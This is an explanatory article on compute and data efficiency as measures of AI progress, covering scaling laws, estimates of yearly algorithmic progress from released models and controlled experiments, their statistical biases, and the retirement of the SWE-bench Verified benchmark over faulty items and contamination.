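# Data and compute efficiency as measures of AI progress, and what they imply for forecasts

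## What is measured: scores, compute efficiency and data efficiency

Compute efficiency measures how much calculation it takes to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system to a fixed level of ability, and data efficiency measures how much text, pictures or practice it takes. Researchers use both to track and forecast progress in AI. The more familiar measure is the benchmark score, usually the share of a standard set of test problems that a system gets right.

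A score measures how well a system performs, while efficiency measures how much compute or data it takes to reach a score chosen beforehand. Computer scientists have long judged ordinary algorithms by their efficiency. If two programs sort the same list, the better one takes fewer steps. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, proposed treating machine learning the same way. They chose the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and counted the arithmetic operations that later systems needed to match it. By 2019 that number had fallen by a factor of 44.

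Part of their motive was that scores are hard to compare, even with each other. Going from 89% to 94% accuracy and going from 94.99% to 99.99% both add five points, but the first removes a little under half of the errors and the second removes all but one in 500.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

Most of the evidence concerns language models, which are programs that predict text. They work on tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers, often many billions, that determine its predictions. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a large body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Post-training then trains the model further on tasks, examples and feedback.

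Researchers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and estimate it with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the six comes from. To predict one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N, which brings the total to 6N per token. Because D counts repeated tokens, a developer who trains a model on the same text four times uses four times as much compute as for a single pass, but no more text.

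The usual measure of how well pretraining went is the loss, a model's average error in predicting held-out text (text not used in training). A lower loss is better. For each token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%, which is good for a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens.

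A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model could remove, because text is never wholly predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the curve to the trained models.

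In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt much of the data from a published chart and found that the original constants were wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected formula is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. Returns diminish fast because the exponents are so small, and a developer needs about seven times as many parameters or tokens to halve the corresponding penalty.

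The table applies the corrected formula to two real models from the company DeepMind, Gopher and Chinchilla, and to an imaginary one.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.97 |
| Imaginary model of Gopher's size | 280 billion | 540 billion | 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.97 |

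Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same amount of compute in training, but the formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla, and it also did better on a wide range of tests that Hoffmann and colleagues ran. Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. A model is compute-optimal when the split between size and data gives the lowest loss for the compute, and Hoffmann and colleagues recommend about 20 tokens per parameter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the model sizes in the original work were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They refitted the law under each reading and still got roughly 20 every time.

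Developers now often deliberately exceed the compute-optimal ratio of training data to parameters. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they do this because a small model trained for a long time is cheap to run. Such a model has used more training compute than was necessary to reach its loss, so comparing models by training compute alone will underrate its training recipe.

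### Multipliers

By the formula, a model of Gopher's size would have to process 80% more tokens to reduce its loss by 0.03. Because such a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in training data, researchers like to convert improvements into multipliers.

A compute multiplier is the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for the same performance. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a model that costs $10 million to train and solves 40% of a set of coding tasks. After an improvement with a multiplier of 2, training a model to the same score would cost $5 million. Amodei writes that leading companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes find one of about 2, and very occasionally find one of about 10.

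Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain in compute efficiency. If two improvements have independent effects and multipliers of 2 and 1.5, a training run of 10^24 FLOP that uses both should match a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP with the old methods. The research group Epoch AI calls all such gains "software progress", whether they come from better algorithms or better data. It also warns that this account is too simple. Some improvements save a larger factor of compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a multiplier is only reliable at the scale where it was measured.

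The data-efficiency multiplier is how many times more data a reference method would need to match a given method. To calculate it, Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, train with a reference method on several amounts of the kind of data they care about, from 4 million to 64 million tokens, and fit a curve that predicts loss from the amount of data. They then train with the method under test and use the curve to find how much data the reference method would need to reach the same loss. To compare two methods, they divide one such amount by the other. The result is more reliable when these amounts fall within the range they tested, as theirs do, than when they have to extend the curve.

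A method can improve data efficiency while reducing compute efficiency. Suppose an old method reaches a certain loss with 100 billion tokens and 10^21 FLOP. A new method reaches the same loss with 50 billion tokens but does four times as much arithmetic on each, so it uses 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Its data-efficiency multiplier is 2 and its compute multiplier is one half. Whether this counts as progress depends on what the developer is short of. A developer with more text than it has the compute to process should keep the old method, while one that has run out of text and has spare compute should adopt the new one.

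Data efficiency can also improve without any new method. Because it is four times larger, the imaginary model in the table matches Chinchilla's loss with well under half of the tokens, though it uses about one and a half times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues had found earlier that larger models reach the same loss with less data. Some gains in data efficiency therefore come from training a larger model with more compute, not from discovering anything about learning.

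Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, took the trade much further. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute, and estimated that a standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best one. This figure compares the limits that their fitted curves approach as model size goes to infinity, so nobody has trained a pair of models that far apart. They studied the question because web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute that developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tests its method separately under scarce and plentiful data because the best way to use compute differs between them.

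### Three things called data efficiency

Researchers use the phrase "data efficiency", or "sample efficiency", for at least three quantities.

Kim and colleagues measure **pretraining text**, the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given loss when trained from scratch.

One measure of data efficiency counts only the additional material a pretrained model needs to learn a new skill. In one experiment by Kotha and Liang, a model trains on 4 billion tokens of text, of which only 4 million come from the field of interest, such as mathematics or code. Mixing ordinary web text back in during the final stage had the same effect as using up to 1.87 times as much material from that field. The multiplier measures only material from that field, not the 4 billion tokens in total.

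**Examples or actions within a single task.** A tester gives a trained model three solved puzzles in the prompt and asks it to solve a fourth, or has it play an unfamiliar game and counts the moves until it wins. Learning a task from the prompt with no change to the model's parameters is called in-context learning. François Chollet's definition of intelligence, as efficiency in acquiring new skills, is closest to the last two quantities.

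A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A model trained on trillions of tokens may need only three examples of a new puzzle because its training data included thousands of similar ones. Its efficiency within the task is real and useful, but it depends on earlier training that the test doesn't count. A claim that a system learns from little data therefore means little unless we know which data was counted.

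Hernandez and Brown use "data efficiency" more loosely, to mean needing fewer passes through the training pictures. They split their gains in compute into this saving and less arithmetic per pass. GoogleNet, a successor to AlexNet, needed 11 times fewer passes to reach AlexNet's accuracy, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much arithmetic, so the overall gain was a factor of 4.3. Because all their models trained on the same collection of pictures, the experiment doesn't show whether GoogleNet could have reached that accuracy with fewer pictures, only that it needed fewer passes through them.

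### Better data, or more learning from the same data

Suppose a company trains a model to last year's level with half of last year's tokens. It may have improved the model recipe, meaning the architecture, optimizer and training settings, so that the model learns more from each token. Or it may have improved the data, by removing spam and duplicates and adding good textbooks, so that each token contains more to learn. The saving is the same either way, so an outsider who knows only the compute, the score and the date cannot tell which change the company made.

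Researchers' statistics also combine better learning with better data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, account for progress by replacing D, the number of training tokens in the scaling law, with "effective data", which is that number times a factor that grows from year to year. The formula uses one factor for both kinds of improvement, so a doubling could mean that models learn twice as much from each token or that the tokens are twice as good. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the measured software progress, though it is not sure the numbers support this.

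Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is hard to count as a gain in compute efficiency. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT with about 3% of the training compute, a multiplier of more than 30. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on, so it would be odd to conclude that anyone had found a way to learn language 30 times more efficiently.

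The distinction between gains from better training text and gains from better training recipes matters for forecasts because the two probably differ in how well they extend to other fields. Developers select and write text to improve particular abilities, which they can do only where good material exists or someone can produce it. A recipe that extracted more from any text should also help in fields with little text. To tell the two kinds of gain apart, an experimenter has to either keep the text fixed and change the recipe, as Kim and colleagues did, or keep the recipe fixed and change the text.

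### The case for scores, and its limits

There is a strong case for measuring AI progress by scores rather than efficiency. Scores are readily available, and they indicate what systems can do. An employer deciding whether to hand over a job, or a government worried about attacks on its computers, needs to know this. For them, it doesn't matter whether a system learned from a billion tokens or a hundred trillion, because its abilities have the same consequences.

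Test scores can measure improvement only until the test saturates, meaning that the best systems all score near the top. Hernandez and Brown note that machines took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits; seven years on ImageNet, a collection of pictures; and nine months on GLUE, a set of language tests.

SWE-bench Verified shows another weakness of benchmark scores. It consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code containing it, and has to fix the fault. Hidden tests then check the fix. OpenAI released this version in 2024, and developers soon reported their results on it routinely. In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and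 asks whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

Software engineers audited 138 benchmark problems that one of OpenAI's models did not reliably solve, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests require a function name that the problem description never mentions. The faulty problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark, so a perfectly competent system that didn't cheat would score not far above 80%.

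The more serious finding is that all three models OpenAI tested (its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the original human repair, or the exact wording of the problem, for some of the tasks, because this material had been in their training data. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting scores on it. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

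The same page reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its harness (the software around a model in a test) and the limits on how much text a model could use. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that the work is useful. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of the projects behind the benchmark to review repairs that had passed the automatic tests, and they would have rejected many of them.

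### The case for efficiency, and its limits

Efficiency measures avoid some of the problems with scores. Their units keep the same meaning over time and across tasks, so a factor of two in compute is the same for classifying images as for writing code. They can also be combined with other quantities that matter to forecasters. Hernandez and Brown point out that gains from hardware and gains from algorithms multiply, which percentages on a test do not. Falling costs also affect who will have an ability, not just when it first appears. Epoch AI observes that many others may soon be able to train what only the richest laboratory can train today. Data efficiency may also be evidence about the learning process itself, which a high score is not, since a system can score well by having seen nearly everything.

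Every efficiency measure needs a test to fix the level of performance being compared, so faults in the test become faults in the measure. Suppose a small model reaches 80% on a benchmark because the answers were in its training text. Compared with an older, much larger model that reached 80% without seeing the answers, it will appear to show an enormous gain in compute efficiency. Epoch AI accepts that training for the test inflates estimates of software progress, but guesses that the effect is modest because models carry over some of what they learn to other work. Using loss as the fixed level avoids badly written test questions, but test text can still leak into the training data, and loss does not directly measure how useful a model is.

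Efficiency gains also can't be calculated for a new ability, because if no earlier system could do the task with any amount of compute or data, there is no earlier figure to compare with the new one. Hernandez and Brown, who argued for measuring efficiency, thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could observe.

The measured efficiency gain can depend heavily on the accuracy chosen as the target. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its images and reached 79.1% accuracy, but it was already at 78.8% after 62 passes. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if training had stopped there, the efficiency gain by 2019 would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

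## Estimates from the historical record of models

Most estimates of how fast compute efficiency improves come from data on released models. Researchers record each model's release date, training compute, and some measure of its ability. If a model from 2023 performs as well as one from 2021 but took a quarter of the compute to train, the compute needed to reach that performance halved each year on average.

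Using the historical record is inexpensive because nobody has to train new models, and it covers a decade of real development. But developers changed the recipe, the training text and the amount of compute at the same time, so researchers have to work out afterwards how much each change contributed.

### A line through the cheapest models

One simple way to estimate how fast compute efficiency improves is to start with the first model that reached a chosen level of ability. The researcher then adds each later model that reached the same level with less compute than any before it. A straight line fitted to these models' compute over time, on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly fall in required compute.

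Ho and colleagues tried a version of this in their 2024 study, using language models from 2019 to 2023. The compute required to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, halved every 5.9 months, roughly a fourfold fall each year. The compute required to match Megatron-LM, an Nvidia model from the same year, halved every 14.9 months, less than a twofold fall each year. The two models perform so similarly that the ranges of loss counted as matching them overlap. The difference in rates therefore probably comes from fitting each trend to so few models, and Ho and colleagues chose not to rely on the method.

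### A scaling law with time terms

They preferred a method that uses every model instead of only those that needed the least compute. They gathered about 230 models with a known date, number of parameters, amount of training data and loss on a standard test text. The data came from about 200 papers and from tests they ran themselves on 25 models. Two of the three test texts came from Wikipedia, and the third was largely newspaper articles. The models date from 2012 to 2023.

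They started from the scaling law and multiplied each input by a factor that grows with time:

N_eff = N × e^(gt)  and  D_eff = D × e^(ht)

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and g and h are yearly growth rates. Effective parameters, N_eff, are the number of parameters that a model from the starting date would need to do as well. Effective data, D_eff, is the corresponding number of tokens. The predicted loss becomes

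L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

The main version leaves out E, the part of the loss that no model can remove, because the records were too noisy to estimate it.

The ordinary scaling law predicts the same loss for two models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, even if one is from 2016 and the other from 2020. If the newer model has a lower loss, the formula can match it only when g or h is above zero. A fitting program adjusts all the constants, including g and h, until the predictions are as close as possible to the recorded losses. Since training compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h and doubles every ln 2/(g + h) years.

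The estimated doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed for a given loss therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Forecasters usually round this factor to 3. Ho and colleagues also compared around 90 versions of the formula. The ten best together gave a doubling time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

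Ho and colleagues calculate that the cumulative effect of better software on language models between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to using 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. They add that no pair of models in their records shows a gain of even 10,000. Observing one that large would have required someone in 2014 to train an old-style model with a huge amount of compute. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and it assumes that an improvement saves the same factor of compute at every scale. The researchers also estimated the separate effect of the transformer, the architecture introduced in 2017 and now used in nearly all language models. It was worth a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of average progress, though the interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7.

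### Whether models got better at using data

Because the formula has separate terms for parameters and data, it should also give a historical rate of data efficiency. From the fitted constants, g is about 0.06 and h is about 0.90. Each year, effective parameters would have grown by 6% and effective data by a factor of about 2.5, so a developer could reach the same loss with about 40% of the previous year's tokens.

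Neither time term differs significantly from zero. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula on many random resamplings of their models, the term for parameters fell whenever the term for data rose. Developers had enlarged their models and datasets together, so a later model's lower loss could be explained by better use of either. The fit therefore determines the total improvement fairly well, but not how much of it came from each.

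The study's alternative models show how uncertain the split between data and parameter gains is. With an extra term for the transformer, the constants imply that effective data grew nearly sevenfold a year while effective parameters shrank by about a third. In a version that counts repeated passes through the same text as more data, the yearly figures are more than twentyfold growth for data and a 40% decline for parameters. These large figures for data depend on parameters becoming much less useful every year, which is hard to believe. Anson Ho, the study's first author, wrote in a 2026 review for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure could even assign most of the gain to parameters.

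Even a precise figure would still have combined the effects of better text and better learning. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment that suggests how large the effect of text can be. Other researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two collections of equal size, one of which included Wikipedia and other high-quality text. On a Wikipedia test, the better collection cut the model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues equate a year of average progress with a fall in perplexity of about 10%. By that measure, choosing text that resembled the test was worth nearly four years of average progress.

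The record is more informative in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, because researchers routinely publish how much practice the program had. Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dorner, who found that the practice needed to reach a fixed score in video games and simulated physical tasks halved every 5 to 18 months. Nobody has estimated a comparable rate for language models from the historical record.

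### Estimates from newer models

Later researchers turned from loss to benchmark scores, which are closer to what people want from a model but saturate within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses saturation by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model gets a number for its ability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty. The predicted score is 50% when the two are equal and rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can therefore be compared, provided other models' results link their tests.

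They then described ability as k × log(compute) + b, where k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe and data. Only three families had enough information: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, they calculated b for the best models of each date and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute required for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

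The estimated yearly factor depends almost entirely on k. It is 5 when k comes from the Llama family, 4 from Llama 2 and 20 from Llama 3.1, and with margins of error the range is 1 to 50. A lower k means that compute adds less to ability, so the formula attributes more of the progress to software. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. When they estimated k from all models at once, the factor fell to 2.7. That is probably too low, because the models with more compute also tended to have better software, which makes compute look more useful than it is.

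They also fitted lines through the models that used the least compute at each of ten levels of ability. The slopes ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, applied the same approach to models from 2023 to 2025. It used compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from an index that averages many benchmarks, and fitted a line at each of a series of score levels. The mean slope, using Scher's subjective weights, was about 60× a year, and the median was 16×.

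The median is more trustworthy than the mean, which is sensitive to extreme results. Ho points out in the review for Epoch AI that at one score level the line implied a fall of 30,000× a year. Scher expected 20× for the following year, well below the title figure, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much of this progress all developers share. It uses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. A regression divides each score into contributions from compute, the release period and the developer, plus a remainder specific to the model. The release period's contribution represents shared progress. From the first period, which ended in September 2023, to the last, which began in July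 2024, shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5.

That gain averages about 3.5× a year over the roughly 19 months between the middles of those periods, but the regression places all of it between the first period and the second, and none between the second and the third. Among the major developers alone, the shared gain is not statistically significant. The differences between developers are much larger. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times. Even after allowing for date and developer, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

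*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the price of running a finished model. It multiplied the number of tokens each model read and wrote during a benchmark by the lowest price on the market. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year from April 2024 to late 2025. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores and 1.7 a year for the lowest.

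Part of this comes from competition and cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models to remove the effect of competition. Anyone can download and run these models, so sellers have little room for a markup. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3× a year. This matches the figure from Ho and colleagues but does not confirm it, because running costs and training compute can move in opposite directions, as when a developer trains a small model for an unusually long time.

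Ho's review for Epoch AI surveys most of these estimates and gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This is higher than the 2024 study's 3× partly because it is meant to include post-training too. Ho says the figure is a judgement rather than a calculation and might change from day to day.

| Source | What is held fixed | Models | Estimated yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
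| Ho and colleagues | Loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text | About 230, from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× in pretraining compute (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Ability on a scale built from 38 benchmarks | Leading models without known distillation | 6× in training compute (1× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Score on an index of benchmarks | Cheapest models at each score, 2023 to 2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean) in training compute |
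| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score, after allowing for developer | 809, from late 2022 to early 2025 | 7.5× in training compute over the whole period, not per year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on a single benchmark | Best-value models, 2024 to 2025 | 5× to 10× in running price; about 3× without competition and hardware |
| Epoch AI | Overall capability | Judgement from earlier studies | 10× in all training compute (2× to 50×) |

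### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher's 60× is a catch-up rate, which measures how quickly other developers use less compute to reach an ability that some model already has. A frontier rate would measure how much software improvements advance the best models at a given amount of compute. Catch-up rates help forecast how soon many developers will have an ability, while frontier rates help forecast when a new one will appear.

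Catching up should be faster, partly because later developers can distill from the model that got there first. They also know which benchmarks matter and can train for them. But Ho notes in the review that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation does not let a developer using that much compute go beyond the best existing ability.

Estimates also depend on the choice of starting point. The first model to reach a level of performance may have used much more compute than it needed, so the next one can reach it with far less. About a month after xAI released Grok 4, OpenAI released GPT-5, which performed about as well and had used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that a careless analyst could turn this into a yearly factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. The difference arose because xAI had used much more compute than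 OpenAI for a similar result, not because anyone had discovered a fivefold improvement in that month.

Mertens and colleagues used the same regression to measure progress at the frontier and below it. At the frontier, the best score rose from 30% for Llama 2 to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute. They conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, and that its growth alone could account for the entire rise. Below the frontier, the compute needed by the smallest model able to score 15% fell by a factor of 50 among the major developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when small developers are included.

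Both results have caveats. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, although compute remained the largest factor when Mertens and colleagues excluded all models with such estimates. The comparison behind the 50-fold saving ends with Minitron, a small model that Nvidia made by cutting down a larger one and distilling it. As with DistilBERT, the compute count leaves out the training of the larger model, so the 50-fold figure overstates the saving for anyone who starts from scratch.

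The true rate of efficiency gains at the frontier may be impossible to observe in the historical record. Measuring it would require comparing a current model with one trained using methods from several years ago and enough compute to match its performance, and no developer has had a reason to pay for training the older kind of model at that scale.

### Reasons to distrust the rates

Developers often do not disclose how much compute they used, so the samples are small and lean towards companies that publish. Errors in the compute estimates especially distort a line fitted through the models that used the least compute. These errors don't cancel, because a model whose compute is underestimated looks like a record and pulls the line down, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out of the sample.

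Post-training causes a different problem. The 2024 study deliberately excluded it. The later ones use scores from models that have had post-training, but their compute figures reflect mostly pretraining, because few developers publish the rest. An improvement from post-training can then seem to have taken almost no compute. The problem is greatest for reasoning models, which also use more compute each time they run because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Mertens and colleagues left ten such models out of their sample for that reason. This is a sizable omission, because an earlier analysis that Ho cites in the review found that the first reasoning models brought about a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

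Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the models they knew were distilled. Including them lowered the yearly factor from 6 to about 5. This small difference is only partly reassuring, because developers often don't disclose distillation and some of the remaining models may have been distilled too.

Whitfill (2025) raises a more basic objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The time terms in the 2024 study assign the same software quality to all models of the same date. The differences between developers that Mertens and colleagues found suggest that this assumption is badly wrong. This matters because developers choose how much compute or data to use partly based on how good their methods are. If software quality were unrelated to those choices, the assumption would do little harm.

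Whitfill works through the case of data, where the growth rate h is the yearly fall in the logarithm of the loss with data held constant, divided by β, the strength of the effect of more data. If the developers with the best methods also have the largest datasets, the effect of their methods is counted as an effect of data, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimate of progress is too low. If instead developers with excellent methods succeed with modest datasets while weaker rivals make up for poor methods with huge ones, large datasets look less useful than they are. β is then underestimated and progress overestimated.

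The effect can be large. Whitfill ran simulations with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The method returned 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill compares two values of β for a hint about which error is the real one. Experiments that keep the training recipe fixed, such as those of Hoffmann and colleagues, give about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues got 0.04 from the historical record. If the experiments are right, the historical value is too low by a factor of about nine, and the estimated rate of progress is too high by the same factor. The correction applies to the growth rate rather than the yearly multiplier. A threefold yearly fall in required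 compute corresponds to a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. Dividing that by nine gives 0.12, so required compute would fall by a factor of only about 1.13 a year.

In the review for Epoch AI, Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill is more cautious and describes the ninefold figure as very much a first pass. The caution is justified because the two values of β measure slightly different things. The experimental value describes how fast the loss approaches a floor of about 1.8, while the main formula of Ho and colleagues has no floor. A curve that falls towards zero needs a smaller exponent to fit the same losses, so some of the gap would exist even if every developer had identical software. Ho and colleagues tried a version with a floor and got a similar β, but the fitted floor was close to zero, so the result is only weak evidence that the missing floor doesn't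 matter. They suspect that the range of model sizes in their records explains the gap.

The general objection holds despite these doubts about the size of the bias, and it applies to nearly every estimate in the table. Ho, Denain and colleagues partly avoid it by measuring the return on compute within families of models that share a recipe, but that measurement rests on 12 models from one company. Whitfill proposes either running experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random, or looking for events that changed how much compute developers had without changing the quality of their methods. Ho, whose study Whitfill criticised, now agrees with Whitfill on the remedy. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they argue that the debate over whether AI could rapidly accelerate its own development rests on shakier data and assumptions than most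 people realise.

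## Experiments that retrain old and new recipes

An experimenter can train models with an old recipe and a new one on the same text and measure the compute each needs to reach the same loss. This avoids the bias Whitfill described in comparisons of released models, because the experimenter decides how much compute each recipe gets. These experiments are expensive, so the models are tiny compared with commercial ones. Hernandez and Brown used this method on image classifiers and, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, rebuilt 15 published models to get their 44-fold figure.

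In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on language models. They wanted to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated from the historical record.

### Swapping out one part at a time

They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each layer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each token's position reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the adjustments changes during training,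 made a difference of less than 5%. The largest gains, a factor of 1.87 each, came from better normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and from using the optimizer Adam instead of plain stochastic gradient descent.

The combined effect of these factors is smaller than their product. When Gundlach and colleagues put back four old components at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, while the product of the separate factors is 3.43. They compare putting a single old component into a modern model to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in the Model T. Multiplying a long list of separately measured compute multipliers will probably overestimate the total.

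Before transformers, the LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the leading architecture for language. It reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can refer back to every earlier token directly. Going from an LSTM to the modern transformer saved a factor of 6.28 at this scale, or 7.9 in a revised version of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues then added rough factors from other researchers' work: 2 for mixture-of-experts models (in which each token passes through only some of the parameters), 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. With the original 6.28, the product is about 60, more than 350 times smaller than 22,000.

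### Gains that grow with compute

They found most of the missing factor when they repeated the comparison at several model sizes, with transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 11 million. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

An improvement whose multiplier grows with compute is called scale-dependent. Suppose that the removable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^−p under the old method and C^−q under the new one, where C is training compute. To match the new method, the old one needs more compute by a factor proportional to

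C^(q/p − 1)

with C now the compute that the new method uses. If p and q are equal, the factor is the same at every scale. If q is larger, as Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers, the factor keeps rising. They found almost no difference in exponent between their modern transformer and one with the four old components, or between Adam and gradient descent.

One old invention can therefore look like steady yearly progress. In the two measurements above, 30 times as much compute raised the gain from 6.3 to 26, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.42. Gundlach and colleagues put the growth of compute in the largest training runs at 4.2× a year. Now imagine a developer who switches from LSTMs to transformers once, never changes the recipe again, and increases compute at that rate:

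| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^15 FLOP | 6.3× |
| 1 | 4.2 × 10^15 FLOP | 11× |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP | 21× |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^16 FLOP | 38× |

An analyst who measures against the LSTM would record software progress of about 82% a year, although the recipe is the same in every row. Measuring against the transformer of year 0, the analyst would record none. Gundlach and colleagues do the same exercise with their own fitted curves and mixture-of-experts transformers at much larger scales. They get 63% a year relative to LSTMs and 0% relative to ordinary transformers.

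The other scale-dependent change they identify is the correction to how developers split compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute for larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed that data should grow as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction instead of measuring it. They assumed that Hoffmann's advice is right and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's. The waste is small at the scales Kaplan's team tested and approaches a factor of 10 for the largest models.

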